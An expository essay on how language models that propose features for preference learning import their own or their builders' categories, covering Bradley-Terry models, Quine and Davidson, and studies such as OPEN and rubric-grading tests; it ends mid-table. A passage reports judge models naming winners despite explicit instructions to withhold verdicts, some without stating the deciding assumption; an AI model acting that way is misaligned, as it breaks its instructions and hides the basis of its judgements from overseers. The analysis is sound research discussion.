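# Whose conceptual scheme enters value learning when language models propose features

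## What a preference learner needs before it can learn

Value learning is artificial intelligence research in which a machine works out what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that it can act on it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as building a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes according to a person's preferences or goals. Many reward functions score outcomes on features, which are describable ways in which options differ, such as the rent of a flat or whether a news article covers science. Engineers have usually written the list of features themselves, but some researchers now ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write it.

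That saves labour, but it also brings a third party into the process. A language model learns how to describe things from text whose writers may not categorize things as a given user does. If the list leaves out a distinction that matters to the user, the later steps still have only the list to work with. How often this happens and how much it distorts the learned preferences are largely empirical questions. But the measurements are hard to interpret without an account of what a feature does in a preference model and what it could mean for two people to have different features.

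### Options, features and weights

Suppose a program advises a family on care for an elderly mother. She can move in with her daughter in another city or take a room in a care home near her current house. The program describes each option by three features, which make up its feature set, the complete list of features it may use. A weight is a number that shows how much a feature counts for or against an option for a particular person. The figures in this example are invented.

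| Feature | With the daughter | Care home | Daughter's weight | Son's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing on hand (0 to 1) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Time with family (0 to 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Monthly cost (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The usual model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The total is the option's utility for that person:

$$u(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x)$$

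For the daughter, having her mother move in comes to 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.6. The care home comes to 1.8 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.2. People do not pick the higher total every time, so the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two totals into a probability of choosing A over B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

Here the gap is 1.4 and the probability is about 0.80. Had the two totals been equal, it would have been one half.

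The formula dates from 1952. In its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p = e^{u}$ gives the version above. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall introduced features in 1973 by treating an item's strength as a linear combination of them. Most reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers, are now trained with the same formula, but a neural network usually produces the score directly, without a list of named features.

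Preference inference runs the calculation backwards, from choices to weights. Suppose the daughter compares many pairs of care homes that differ only by 0.5 in time with family, and she picks the home with more family time 82 times out of 100. The logarithm of 82/18 is about 1.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives a weight of 3. Real methods fit all the weights at once, but simple comparisons still help. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, has the judge compare only pairs that differ in at most two features.

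*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) formally assumes that a true set of weights on the listed dimensions, together with a "temperature" for how strongly differences in score sway the person, generates the person's choices. It also assumes that the answers are independent of one another. If either assumption fails, the procedure still returns numbers, and they may even predict well, but nobody can read them as the person's actual weights.

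The family's program uses a thin notion of value, in which valuing something just means having a weight on a listed feature. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment researchers for encoding the preferences people display and rarely trying to define values. The criticism seems fair, but a builder can accept a thin notion if the list of features is good.

### Weighing and dividing

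The son agrees with his sister about what is at stake, but he cares more about nursing and less about time together. With his weights, the care home leads by 2.4 to 1.2, and the model predicts a 23 per cent chance that he will choose his sister's house. The siblings disagree about weights, and preference models handle that kind of disagreement well.

Like the son, an aunt chooses the care home, but she divides the situation into different features. The home is round the corner from the street where the mother has lived for fifty years, so the mother would keep the same grocer and neighbours, and the aunt thinks this is what the decision is about. No weighting of the three listed features expresses her reason, so a program that can adjust only those weights will probably raise its estimate of how much the aunt values nursing.

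*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal et al., 2024) separates the same two tasks in modelling preferences, which are finding out which features are relevant and how important they are relative to each other. Most work on personal differences concentrates on importance. For example, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) starts from a case in which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. With a single reward function, either 49 per cent of people get the answer they don't prefer every time or, if the system alternates in proportion, everyone gets it about half the time. The paper proposes learning one set of features from the choices of many raters, freezing it, and fitting only the weights to each new person.

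This is a sensible design, and because the features come from people's choices, they need not match anyone's vocabulary. But the newcomer still gets features learned from earlier raters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population of users. With a fixed number of raters, that bound never falls to zero, however many examples each rater supplies, so more data from the same people does not make up for leaving others out.

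### A word without an English equivalent

The aunt's reason was at least easy to put into English, but the Korean word *jeong* is harder. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, the computer scientist Been Kim (2023) places it somewhere between liking and love, and says that it is never romantic and develops only with time. Kim argues that an outsider would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it properly.

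*Clinical Correlates of Hwa-Byung and a Proposal for a New Anger Disorder*, a psychiatric paper on a Korean anger syndrome, defines jeong as a complex of loving, liking, caring, bonding and attaching that develops over a long relationship with a person or an object. It includes mother-love, friendship, attachment to one's hometown, and love for a lover (*ae-jeong*), which is hard to reconcile with Kim's "never romantic". Even people who explain the word to outsiders define it differently, so a builder should not expect "the Korean category" to be a single fixed thing.

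If the mother in the example is Korean, her ties to her daughter, her neighbours and her street might all fall under jeong, while the program has only "time with family". English has no word for jeong, but someone could still describe it roughly by adding the feature "keeps her close to the people and places she has grown attached to over the years". The more common danger is that nobody thinks to add such a feature.

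Kim uses the word to make the point that the concepts humans can put into words only partly overlap with a machine's concepts. The machine has no concept for some things that people value. It may have concepts for others, but in a form that people cannot read.

A conceptual scheme here means the way a person or community divides the world into kinds and decides which differences matter. A feature list from a language model might follow the user's own scheme or that of the community in which the user grew up. The scheme might come with a language, so that the same model lists different features when someone asks it in Korean. The list might also follow the scheme of the people who wrote most of the training text, or of the engineer who worded the request. It is also possible that the model's divisions match those of no human group.

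### Quine and Davidson

Philosophers have argued for decades over whether talk of different schemes makes sense. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist can test this guess only by pointing at things, asking "gavagai?" and noting whether the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so both translations fit every answer. To rule one out, the linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine's reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, is that the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

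Quine concluded that no fact settles what the word refers to, not just that the fact is hard to find. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its data, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even all the physical facts would not determine which translation is correct. Other critics pointed out that the argument also applies to one's own language, so speakers would not know what they themselves mean. Quine did allow that translation works in practice, since a translator picks "rabbit" because it makes conversation go smoothly.

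A builder can leave the dispute about facts unresolved, but the same problem with evidence arises in preference learning, because choices are much like the speaker's yes and no. If every option that gives the mother more time with family also keeps her among old neighbours, no number of choices between those options will distinguish the two considerations. No experiment can separate rabbits from rabbit parts in Quine's puzzle, but a designer can make up an option that gives the mother more time with family away from her old neighbours, and tests like this can often resolve the ambiguity.

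Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the notion of a conceptual scheme. He treats a scheme as a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another, so a different scheme means a failure of translation. He argues that we cannot make sense of a total failure. Defenders of the idea say that an alien scheme either organises reality or experience, or fits it. Davidson replies that one can organise only something that already has parts, as one arranges the shoes and shirts in a closet, and that a language which picks out such familiar parts will be very like our own. Fitting all possible evidence, he argues, is just being true. An alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson argues that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation into one we know.

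Davidson also rejects the idea that a partial failure of translation could show that two people have different conceptual schemes. If a companion watches a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl, he may have misjudged the rigging, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and can only start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. When a disagreement remains, no principle forces the interpreter to attribute it to the speaker's concepts rather than his beliefs.

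Xinli Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, replies that Davidson's argument defeats only the notion of a scheme as a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true. Wang also quotes Quine's answer that, instead of a very alien scheme, he could have spoken of a language "awkward or baffling to translate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science and one of Davidson's targets, came to hold that translation fails locally, for small groups of terms that define one another, because two taxonomies sort the same objects in conflicting ways.

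The outcome of this debate hardly matters for building a preference learner, because Davidson concedes that a language may contain simple predicates that match no predicate in some other language. He writes that such breakdowns are clear enough when most of the surrounding translation succeeds. Jeong is a local breakdown of this kind, because Korean speakers use one word for mother-love and attachment to a hometown, and English speakers do not. People can also draw finer or coarser distinctions, as when sailors tell a ketch from a yawl and others just see a sailing boat. And they can share every distinction but notice different ones first.

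People can differ in all these ways without having untranslatable minds, and researchers can test for each difference by asking people to sort items into groups, judge two cases that differ in only one respect, or say without prompting what matters about a choice. Such tests alone cannot settle whether a difference lies in concepts or in beliefs. If the aunt calls the move to another city neglect and the son does not, they may mean different things by the word or expect different outcomes for their relative. Either way, a single score for "avoids neglect" will misdescribe one of their views.

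### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what a person values, and can value at all, depends on the concepts the person is using at the time. Their example is someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the person knows about the lane might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. Rane and colleagues support the claim with a formal bound and an experiment on routes through a maze. They use "concepts" to mean what someone notices or understands in a particular situation, so applying their argument to someone whose culture has no category for bike lanes is an extrapolation.

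Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) make the general case in a companion paper, *Concept Alignment*. They use Quine's rabbit to argue that shared words do not guarantee shared concepts. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, for example, would misunderstand each other about "motion". *Concept Alignment* also describes a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of juice into two glasses and still thinks the tall thin one holds more than the short wide one. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still quarrel over what is fair. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the child lacking a concept of volume. Davidson could reply that the child merely has a false belief about the glasses, and the example does not settle which explanation is right. Either way, an observer who watched only the quarrel would be wrong to infer a difference in values.

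*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) takes "prerequisite" to mean that researchers should first make people's and machines' representations of a situation comparable, and only then optimise for values. It accepts that current training methods succeed where the two sides already share a representation, which may be most of the time for users who resemble the designers. The remedy in the 2023 paper by Rane and colleagues instead estimates a person's concepts and rewards together, much as Davidson's interpreter works out meanings and beliefs together. The defensible claim is therefore the weaker one that an inference about values can go badly wrong if it takes the concepts for granted.

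*Concept Alignment* also leaves a gap by setting its standard as what one could expect of a reasonable human. Its example is an apple, which most adults supposedly picture as red and sweet. Rane and colleagues admit that someone from a region without apples would differ, and they rely on conversation to repair the mismatch. A preference learner with a fixed feature set can't repair it that way, and the term "human concepts" doesn't specify which humans its builder should ask.

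When a language model supplies the features, the claim becomes a chain of steps that can each be checked, from the categories people use to the categories the model uses, then to the features it proposes and the weights the system infers. Each step can fail separately. A model may explain jeong perfectly well when asked, yet leave it off a list of what matters in caring for a parent. The omission may do little harm if old attachments and time with family nearly always go together in the available options. A list may also look right while the model scores "close to family" by who shares a household, when the user would count a neighbour of fifty years. So evidence that a model groups objects as Americans do, for instance, is evidence only about its categories, and someone still has to check the feature lists and the weights.

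## How a language model supplies the features, step by step

Handa and colleagues built a system called OPEN to learn which news articles a person would like to read. OPEN uses GPT-4 to list the features, rank them, phrase questions in English and score real articles. Ordinary statistical methods handle the remaining steps, including estimating the weight of each feature.

### From a request to ten topics

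The engineers' categories enter first. Handa and colleagues told GPT-4 that the task was to learn what topics a user likes to read about online, and asked for ten yes-or-no topics that might affect the choice of an article. Because the prompt asks only for topics, it rules out an article's length and tone, and the reader's trust in the newspaper.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to leave out any feature for which the user's preference "would be obvious". This avoids needless questions, such as whether someone wants accurate news. But GPT-4 has to guess what is obvious, and a preference that nearly everyone in one community shares may divide people in another. If GPT-4 leaves out such a feature, OPEN cannot find out that a user's preference about it is unusual.

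The ten topics cover politics, business, technology, science, health, education, sport, the arts, food and travel, each paired with a related subject, as in "sports and recreation". Religion, family life and local news are missing. Several entries are merged features, which combine two considerations that some people keep apart. A reader who follows climate policy but skips particle physics gets a single weight for "science and environment", which describes neither preference well. The list does little to show that GPT-4 divides the news as Americans do, because it resembles the section headings of newspapers in many countries.

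Each option in a question combines two of the ten topics, which allows 45 options and 990 different pairs. OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, meaning the pair whose answer should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. GPT-4 then puts the pair into words and invents an article to illustrate each option. If it illustrates "sports and recreation" with a story about American football, a cricket fan may well pick the other article, and OPEN will lower its estimate of how much that person likes sport. The wording step is still useful, since participants specified their preferences much less accurately when they had to interpret the raw feature codes themselves.

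To predict a choice between two real articles, OPEN needs a number for every topic in each article. GPT-4 supplies these numbers too, using the headline and opening lines.

Each condition of the study had between 39 and 48 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. OPEN's accuracy rose faster than that of versions in which GPT-4 generated the pairs or made the predictions. The model's assumptions remain even without a feature list. In another version, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions with no list, and one participant complained that the chatbot behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

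The study provides little evidence about users outside the United States. Its participants were American readers choosing among articles from an American newspaper, so any American slant in the topics would have done little harm. Handa and colleagues call for tests with other population groups and name the fixed feature set as a limitation.

### What a low rank costs

Handa and colleagues also had GPT-4 put the topics in order, from most to least likely to interest the user. OPEN uses this order to set its prior, which is its belief about each weight before the user has answered anything. Every prior is centred on zero, but the priors differ in width:

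$$s_i = 1.2 - 0.12\,i$$

Here $i$ is the topic's place in the ranking, and $s_i$ multiplies a base width that all topics share. Handa and colleagues do not say whether the count starts at 0 or 1. If it starts at 0, the width falls from 1.20 for the first topic to 0.12 for the tenth. If it starts at 1, the width falls from 1.08 to 0, so no answer could move the tenth weight.

Even on the milder reading, a low rank is expensive. Suppose the base width is 1 and a reader sees ten pairs of articles that differ only in one topic. She picks the article with that topic nine times. After $k$ such picks out of $n$, the most probable weight $\theta$ satisfies

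$$\frac{\theta}{s^2} = k - \frac{n}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

If GPT-4 ranked the topic first, the solution is 1.40, and the model predicts that she will choose such an article 80 per cent of the time. If GPT-4 ranked it last, the same ten answers give a weight of 0.06 and a prediction of 51 per cent, which is almost a coin toss. The left-hand side of the equation is the pull of the prior towards zero. A prior ten times narrower pulls a hundred times harder, so the reader would have to answer 1,000 such questions, at the same rate, to bring the weight up to 1.40. (OPEN approximates this calculation with a sample of imaginary users, so its own figures would differ somewhat.)

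She would probably not get even the ten questions. OPEN's initial estimate of the tenth weight is close to zero and nearly certain, so an answer about it can remove very little uncertainty, and the system's questions will tend to be about the topics at the top of the list. The tenth topic is on the list, but in a short session it behaves almost like a missing feature, a consideration that has no counterpart in the feature set.

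The formula is based on the idea that people differ more over features that matter more. That may often be true, but a feature can matter little to most people and still divide them. Most readers may ignore religious news, while for a minority it decides what they read. A model that ranks topics by their likely interest to an average user would put religion low, and OPEN would then treat religion as a topic on which people hardly differ. Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten topics themselves, and those rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned.

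### Other ways to ask for a list

GPT-4 wrote OPEN's list from a description of the domain alone. In *FaST* (2025), a method for personalizing chatbots with little data, the language model is first given examples of choices from the dataset. It is instructed to propose "global" features, not ones specific to "a particular subset of choices". This keeps the list short, but makes it less likely to include considerations that come up only occasionally, as loyalty to an old neighbourhood might. The model also describes the lowest and highest score on each feature, and a model then uses those descriptions to score the answers. Even if a user would have given a feature the same name, the model has defined what counts as a high score.

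*GUIDE* (2026) can add a new preference dimension only if that dimension passes three tests. It must correspond to at least one recorded feature of the options, cover something no existing dimension covers, and not combine conflicting features. None of these tests depends on a language model's opinion of what matters, which is an advantage. But if a care-home database does not record which homes are near a resident's old street, the first test would exclude the aunt's reason from the previous section, however clearly she explained it.

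A preference learner can also do without named features. *BED-LLM* (2025) represents a person's taste in films as a paragraph of text and chooses questions that should narrow down which paragraph fits. This leaves no list of features to inspect, although a language model still writes the questions. A language model also played the user in the film experiment, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the questions suit people, whose tastes may not vary in the same ways as those a model simulates.

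### Condensing a thousand reasons

OPEN produces its whole list of features from a single request, leaving few intermediate steps to examine. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) builds its list in stages and publishes the prompts for each. It starts from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways, and a choice between them does not reveal which difference mattered. It represents every option by an embedding, a string of 4,096 numbers that a neural network computes from the option's text. The aim is to find a few directions among those numbers that people would recognise as reasons for a choice.

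1. A program draws 100 pairs of options from a collection, some pairs similar and others very different.
2. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, imagines "a large, diverse group of people" choosing between the two and writes five reasons for each side. This gives about 1,000 reasons.
3. Qwen merges the reasons into roughly 50 themes and condenses the most frequent ones into named dimensions, with a description of each dimension's low and high end.
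4. Qwen compares options on each dimension, with about 30 comparisons per option. It judges each pair in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the consistent verdicts into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in the embedding that best predicts those scores.

The dimensions then serve as the features for preference inference.

The prompts show how the list narrows. Each reason has to be a single general concept, in under 15 words if possible. The aunt would struggle to fit her reason for preferring the care home round the corner into that format. The prompt for the merging stage includes the instruction to "be aggressive" and describes the material as reasons "that people gave", although Qwen wrote all of them. A theme's frequency is therefore how often Qwen produced it, and a theme that Qwen seldom produces is unlikely to survive, however important it is to actual people.

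For moral dilemmas, Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the ten dimensions along which the options in the collection varied most: moral integrity, social harmony, informality, tradition adherence, efficiency, privacy, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. None is about harm, fairness or what people owe their parents. Qwen may never have proposed such dimensions, or the merging or final selection may have removed them.

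The descriptions also contain moral judgements. The low end of "moral integrity" covers actions that may compromise a person's ethics "for convenience or gain", and the typical person there "prioritizes outcomes over ethical consistency". Many consequentialists, who hold that outcomes make an action right or wrong, would not consider prioritizing outcomes a sign of low integrity. "Social harmony" runs from "individualistic" to "collectivist" and combines group cohesion, community standards and social norms. Someone who would do anything for a cousin but ignores what the neighbours think does not fit anywhere on that scale.

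We can't tell from the list whether such divisions are Western, or whether training by a Chinese company influenced them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions "may inherit biases from the labeling LLM" and say they did not audit them against an external taxonomy.

### What the dimensions capture

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to four collections and measured how much of the variation each set of dimensions captures. They compared the results with principal component analysis, which finds the directions that capture the most variation, whether or not anyone can name them.

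| Collection | Dimensions | Variation captured | Share of the maximum for that many directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% |
| Films | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% |

The variation is among the embeddings of the options and does not depend on people's choices. An embedding also reflects names, settings and turns of phrase, which most people would ignore, so the first row does not mean that the list covers 15 per cent of what people care about in a dilemma. The low figure for chatbot answers is hard to interpret for the same reason. That collection had only 50 answers, and much of the variation among them may come from their subjects.

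Choices are better evidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues recruited 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films, and each person made 20 choices. About a third only made choices, while the rest also corrected the model's inferences, a step discussed later with the remedies. For the choice-only group, a preference model using Qwen's ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

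This is good evidence that the reasons Qwen attributes to people resemble their actual reasons closely enough to help. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did better than principal components on dilemmas and roughly matched them on films. Neither baseline is a list that people wrote, so the experiment cannot show what the model's list lacks. The gains are also averages, so a small group whose reasons the ten dimensions miss could gain nothing and hardly lower the figure.

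### Principles drawn from past choices

Starting from choices that people have already made might avoid these problems. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model looks at pairs of chatbot answers, along with people's verdicts on them, and proposes principles that would explain the verdicts. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well the remaining principles account for the verdicts, and discards those that do so poorly. The result is a "constitution", a short list of principles meant to let a language model reproduce the original choices as closely as possible.

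Unlike OPEN and Qwen's pipeline, this method uses people's choices to check the feature set itself. But the check can only remove principles, and the later steps cannot add a consideration the model never proposed. Keeping one principle per cluster can also merge two that some people would distinguish.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divide this process into three stages. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which answer each principle favours, and an executor combines those decisions into a verdict. They tested six language models on three datasets and found that the choice of model or method matters at every stage.

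They compared how DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini discovered principles on PRISM, a collection of conversations about social and ethical questions. DeepSeek's principles emphasize relationships and showing understanding of the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's focus more on inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice, for example on cash flow. Yet the two lists reproduced new human verdicts about equally well, at 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. So a feature set can predict people's choices as well as another set does without containing the reasons those people had. The comparison used only one list from each model, and some of the difference between the lists may be due to chance, since the procedure samples its examples.

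The figures for annotators are firmer. When two different models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 per cent of the time. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs 81 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore instability within each model, but the remaining gap of about eight points suggests that models interpret the same words differently. Executors also disagreed. A language model that read the whole constitution reached the same verdict as a simple majority vote of the principles in only 73 per cent of cases. The language model was more accurate, at 64.5 per cent against 60.7 per cent for the vote. Clifford and colleagues attribute some of that accuracy to the model's own preferences, which are not in the written principles.

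Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, fix the list of features in advance and use a model only to attribute human choices to them. The list covers five dimensions (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness), with five sub-features in each. For each human choice, GPT-4o names the sub-feature in every dimension that probably led to it, so a choice made for some other reason still receives five labels. They observed that the mix of features drifts as a chatbot trains on its own output over several rounds, and their method holds the mix at its original proportions. If GPT-4o mislabeled the choices, the method preserves proportions that were wrong from the start.

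### Scores and verdicts

Engineers often have a language model grade answers by a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric supplies features but often omits their weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone who asks how to get to campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first reply meets two of the rubric's four criteria, and the second meets the other two. If the first reply's criteria weigh 0.35 each and the second's weigh 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Both sets of weights are consistent with the rubric, so a model that simply names a winner adds its own value judgement. The paper calls this silent value completion.

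In one test, six open-weight models received exact results on five criteria, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their instructions were to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was ahead on some criterion, and not to count which answer was ahead on more. The models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 instances a model picked the same answer when the order was reversed, and it was always the answer ahead on more criteria. In effect, the models had weighted all the criteria equally.

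Reasoning nearly removes this fault, at least when the rule is explicit. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, working from the text of the answers, never broke it in 400 conflicts. When the instructions gave no rule for resolving conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that decided its choice. A builder can prevent most of this by writing the rule down or by learning the weights from the user.

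Scoring errors are harder to correct. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four human raters agreed exactly about which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. In every pair, these criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. It had followed the rule, but it found no conflict because it applied "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" to the answers differently from all four raters.

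People differ from one another in this way too. Pan and colleagues used a fixed rule to predict each rater's overall verdict from scores on those three criteria. The prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 cases when it used the rater's own scores, and in 780 (29 per cent) when it used the average scores of three other raters. Raters may adjust their scores to fit a verdict they have already reached, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, a system that scores every option once, for all users, can wrongly predict the verdict of a person whose stated criteria are exactly the ones on its list.

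### Deciding what a robot sees

Robots that learn by imitation face a similar problem, because a demonstration does not show which parts of the scene matter. A person who hands over an orange may have meant to fetch an orange in particular, a fruit, or any object. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to select the relevant parts. GPT-4 receives the goal in words and a list of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. The program then blanks out the irrelevant objects, and the robot learns from the rest of the picture.

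In simulation, this worked better than learning from the full picture with the same number of demonstrations. It also took people much less time than selecting the relevant features by hand. One of the goals was to pick up "something from a typical kitchen", and what is typical depends on whose kitchen it is. The first three authors defined the correct answers, and the 18 people who selected features by hand came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology community, so GPT-4 had to match the expectations of a fairly small group.

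An error here is more serious than a low rank in OPEN. If GPT-4 wrongly rules out an object, the robot sees only a blank where the object was, and further demonstrations cannot correct the mistake. Peng and colleagues also tried a version in which a person reviews GPT-4's selection first, and another in which the robot keeps the original picture alongside the edited one. They point out that the method assumes the features can be expressed in language. In their tests on a real robot, most failures occurred because the software detected an object but could not describe it properly.

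### Where the categories enter

The last column of this table follows from how the systems work. Nobody has measured it in an experiment.

| Step | What enters | Can the user's choices correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the domain | The engineer's idea of what kind of thing a feature is, such as "topics" in the request by Handa and colleagues | No |
| Proposing features | The considerations the model associates with the domain, and its view of which preferences are obvious | No, because a missing feature has no weight to adjust |
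| Condensing and naming | Decisions about which reasons are the same, as when Qwen merges themes for Wojtowicz and colleagues | No, because both parts of a merged feature share one weight |
| Ranking | A guess about how much people differ on each feature | Yes, but it may take up to a hundred times as many answers, and a width of zero rules it out |
| Wording the questions | The examples that stand for a feature | Partly, if the examples vary |
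| Scoring the options | The model's reading of each feature, which differed from that of four raters in the test by Pan and colleagues | Only if the scores are off by a constant factor, which the weight can absorb |
| Combining the scores | Weights that the judge supplies without saying so | Yes, if the system learns the user's weights and uses them instead |
| Hiding what seems irrelevant | A yes-or-no judgement of relevance, as in the robots of Peng and colleagues | No, unless the system keeps the original picture |

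## What a missing or merged feature does to the inferred preference

When a consideration is not listed as a separate feature, like the aunt's concern for the mother's old street, the weights of the listed features usually absorb its influence. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how far those weights move. In the two examples below, the starting figures are invented and the rest are calculated from the formula.

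### A missing feature

Suppose a hospital's program learns how a seriously ill patient wants her doctors to handle decisions about treatment. They could tell her the diagnosis alone and let her decide, for instance, or they could call in the family to agree on a plan. She cares about her autonomy, $a$, and about family harmony, $h$, and harmony counts for twice as much:

$$u = 1 \cdot a + 2 \cdot h$$

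The program's list includes autonomy but not harmony. In every pair of options she compares, one gives her one more unit of autonomy than the other. In 75 per cent of the pairs, that option also gives one unit less harmony, because her relatives resent being left out. In the other 25 per cent, it gives one unit more harmony, perhaps because her relatives were quarrelling over who should decide for her.

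| Harmony in the more autonomous option | Share of pairs | Its true advantage | Chance that she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit less | 75% | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |
| One unit more | 25% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95% |
| Average over all pairs | | | 44% |

The only pattern the program can detect is that the more autonomous option wins 44 per cent of the time. The weight that fits this best is

$$\hat{w} = \ln\frac{0.44}{0.56} \approx -0.24$$

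The true weight is +1, so even the sign is wrong. The program would report that the patient slightly prefers to have less say. If the hospital then offers her two plans that are equally good for family harmony, the model predicts a 44 per cent chance that she will choose the one that gives her more autonomy, when the true figure is 73 per cent.

Checking the model against her past choices may not expose the problem, because its average prediction for those pairs is exactly right. If it always predicts that she will choose the less autonomous option, it will be correct 56 per cent of the time, while a model with both features would be correct 79 per cent of the time. But nobody has built the second model, and without that comparison, 56 per cent looks like the result of the patient's indecision.

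Part of the error comes from using choices instead of ratings. If the patient could rate each option's utility accurately, the average gain from more autonomy would be 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and a regression on her ratings would give autonomy a weight of zero. A choice shows which option won but not by how much, so the few pairs in which she strongly favours autonomy count for less.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others, even with unlimited data. Least-squares regression on utilities would instead recover each option's average utility.

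Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on everyone's choices together, so the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose information they need to afford college. The hidden context here is a fact about the person choosing. A user's community could also be hidden context if a builder pools answers from several communities, and a majority's mild preference could then outweigh a minority's strong one.

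### A merged feature

Now suppose the hospital's list includes "respect", which covers two things for this patient. She gives a weight of 2 to respect for persons, such as asking for her consent, and a weight of −1 to deference to rank, such as never contradicting the senior doctor. In half the pairs the options differ by one unit of respect for persons, and in the other half by one unit of deference. The program scores both differences as one unit of respect.

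She picks the "more respectful" option 88 per cent of the time when it shows more respect for persons, and 27 per cent of the time when it shows more deference. The average is 57 per cent, which gives a fitted weight of about +0.30. The model therefore predicts 57 per cent for every pair, which is too low when the difference is respect for persons and too high when it is deference.

Another community might have the weights swapped, with −1 for respect for persons and 2 for deference. Its members pick the "more respectful" option 27 per cent of the time in the first kind of pair and 88 per cent in the second. The average is again 57 per cent, and the fitted weight is again +0.30. Someone comparing the two communities by fitted weight would conclude that they agree about respect, although they want opposite things.

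The match is exact only because each kind of difference makes up half of the pairs. If 80 per cent of the pairs concerned respect for persons, the fitted weights would be +1.14 for the first community and −0.44 for the second. The program would then detect a disagreement, but it would wrongly suggest that the second community dislikes respect. The result of a comparison between cultures can therefore depend on which options the researchers happened to include.

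### When the error does little harm

The damage from a missing feature depends on how much the person cares about that feature and how it varies with the listed ones. In this table, the patient's true weight for autonomy stays at 1 and the rest of the example changes.

| True weight of harmony | Harmony in the more autonomous option | Fitted weight of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always the same as in the other option | 1.00 |
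| 0.5 | Less in half of the pairs, more in half | 0.94 |
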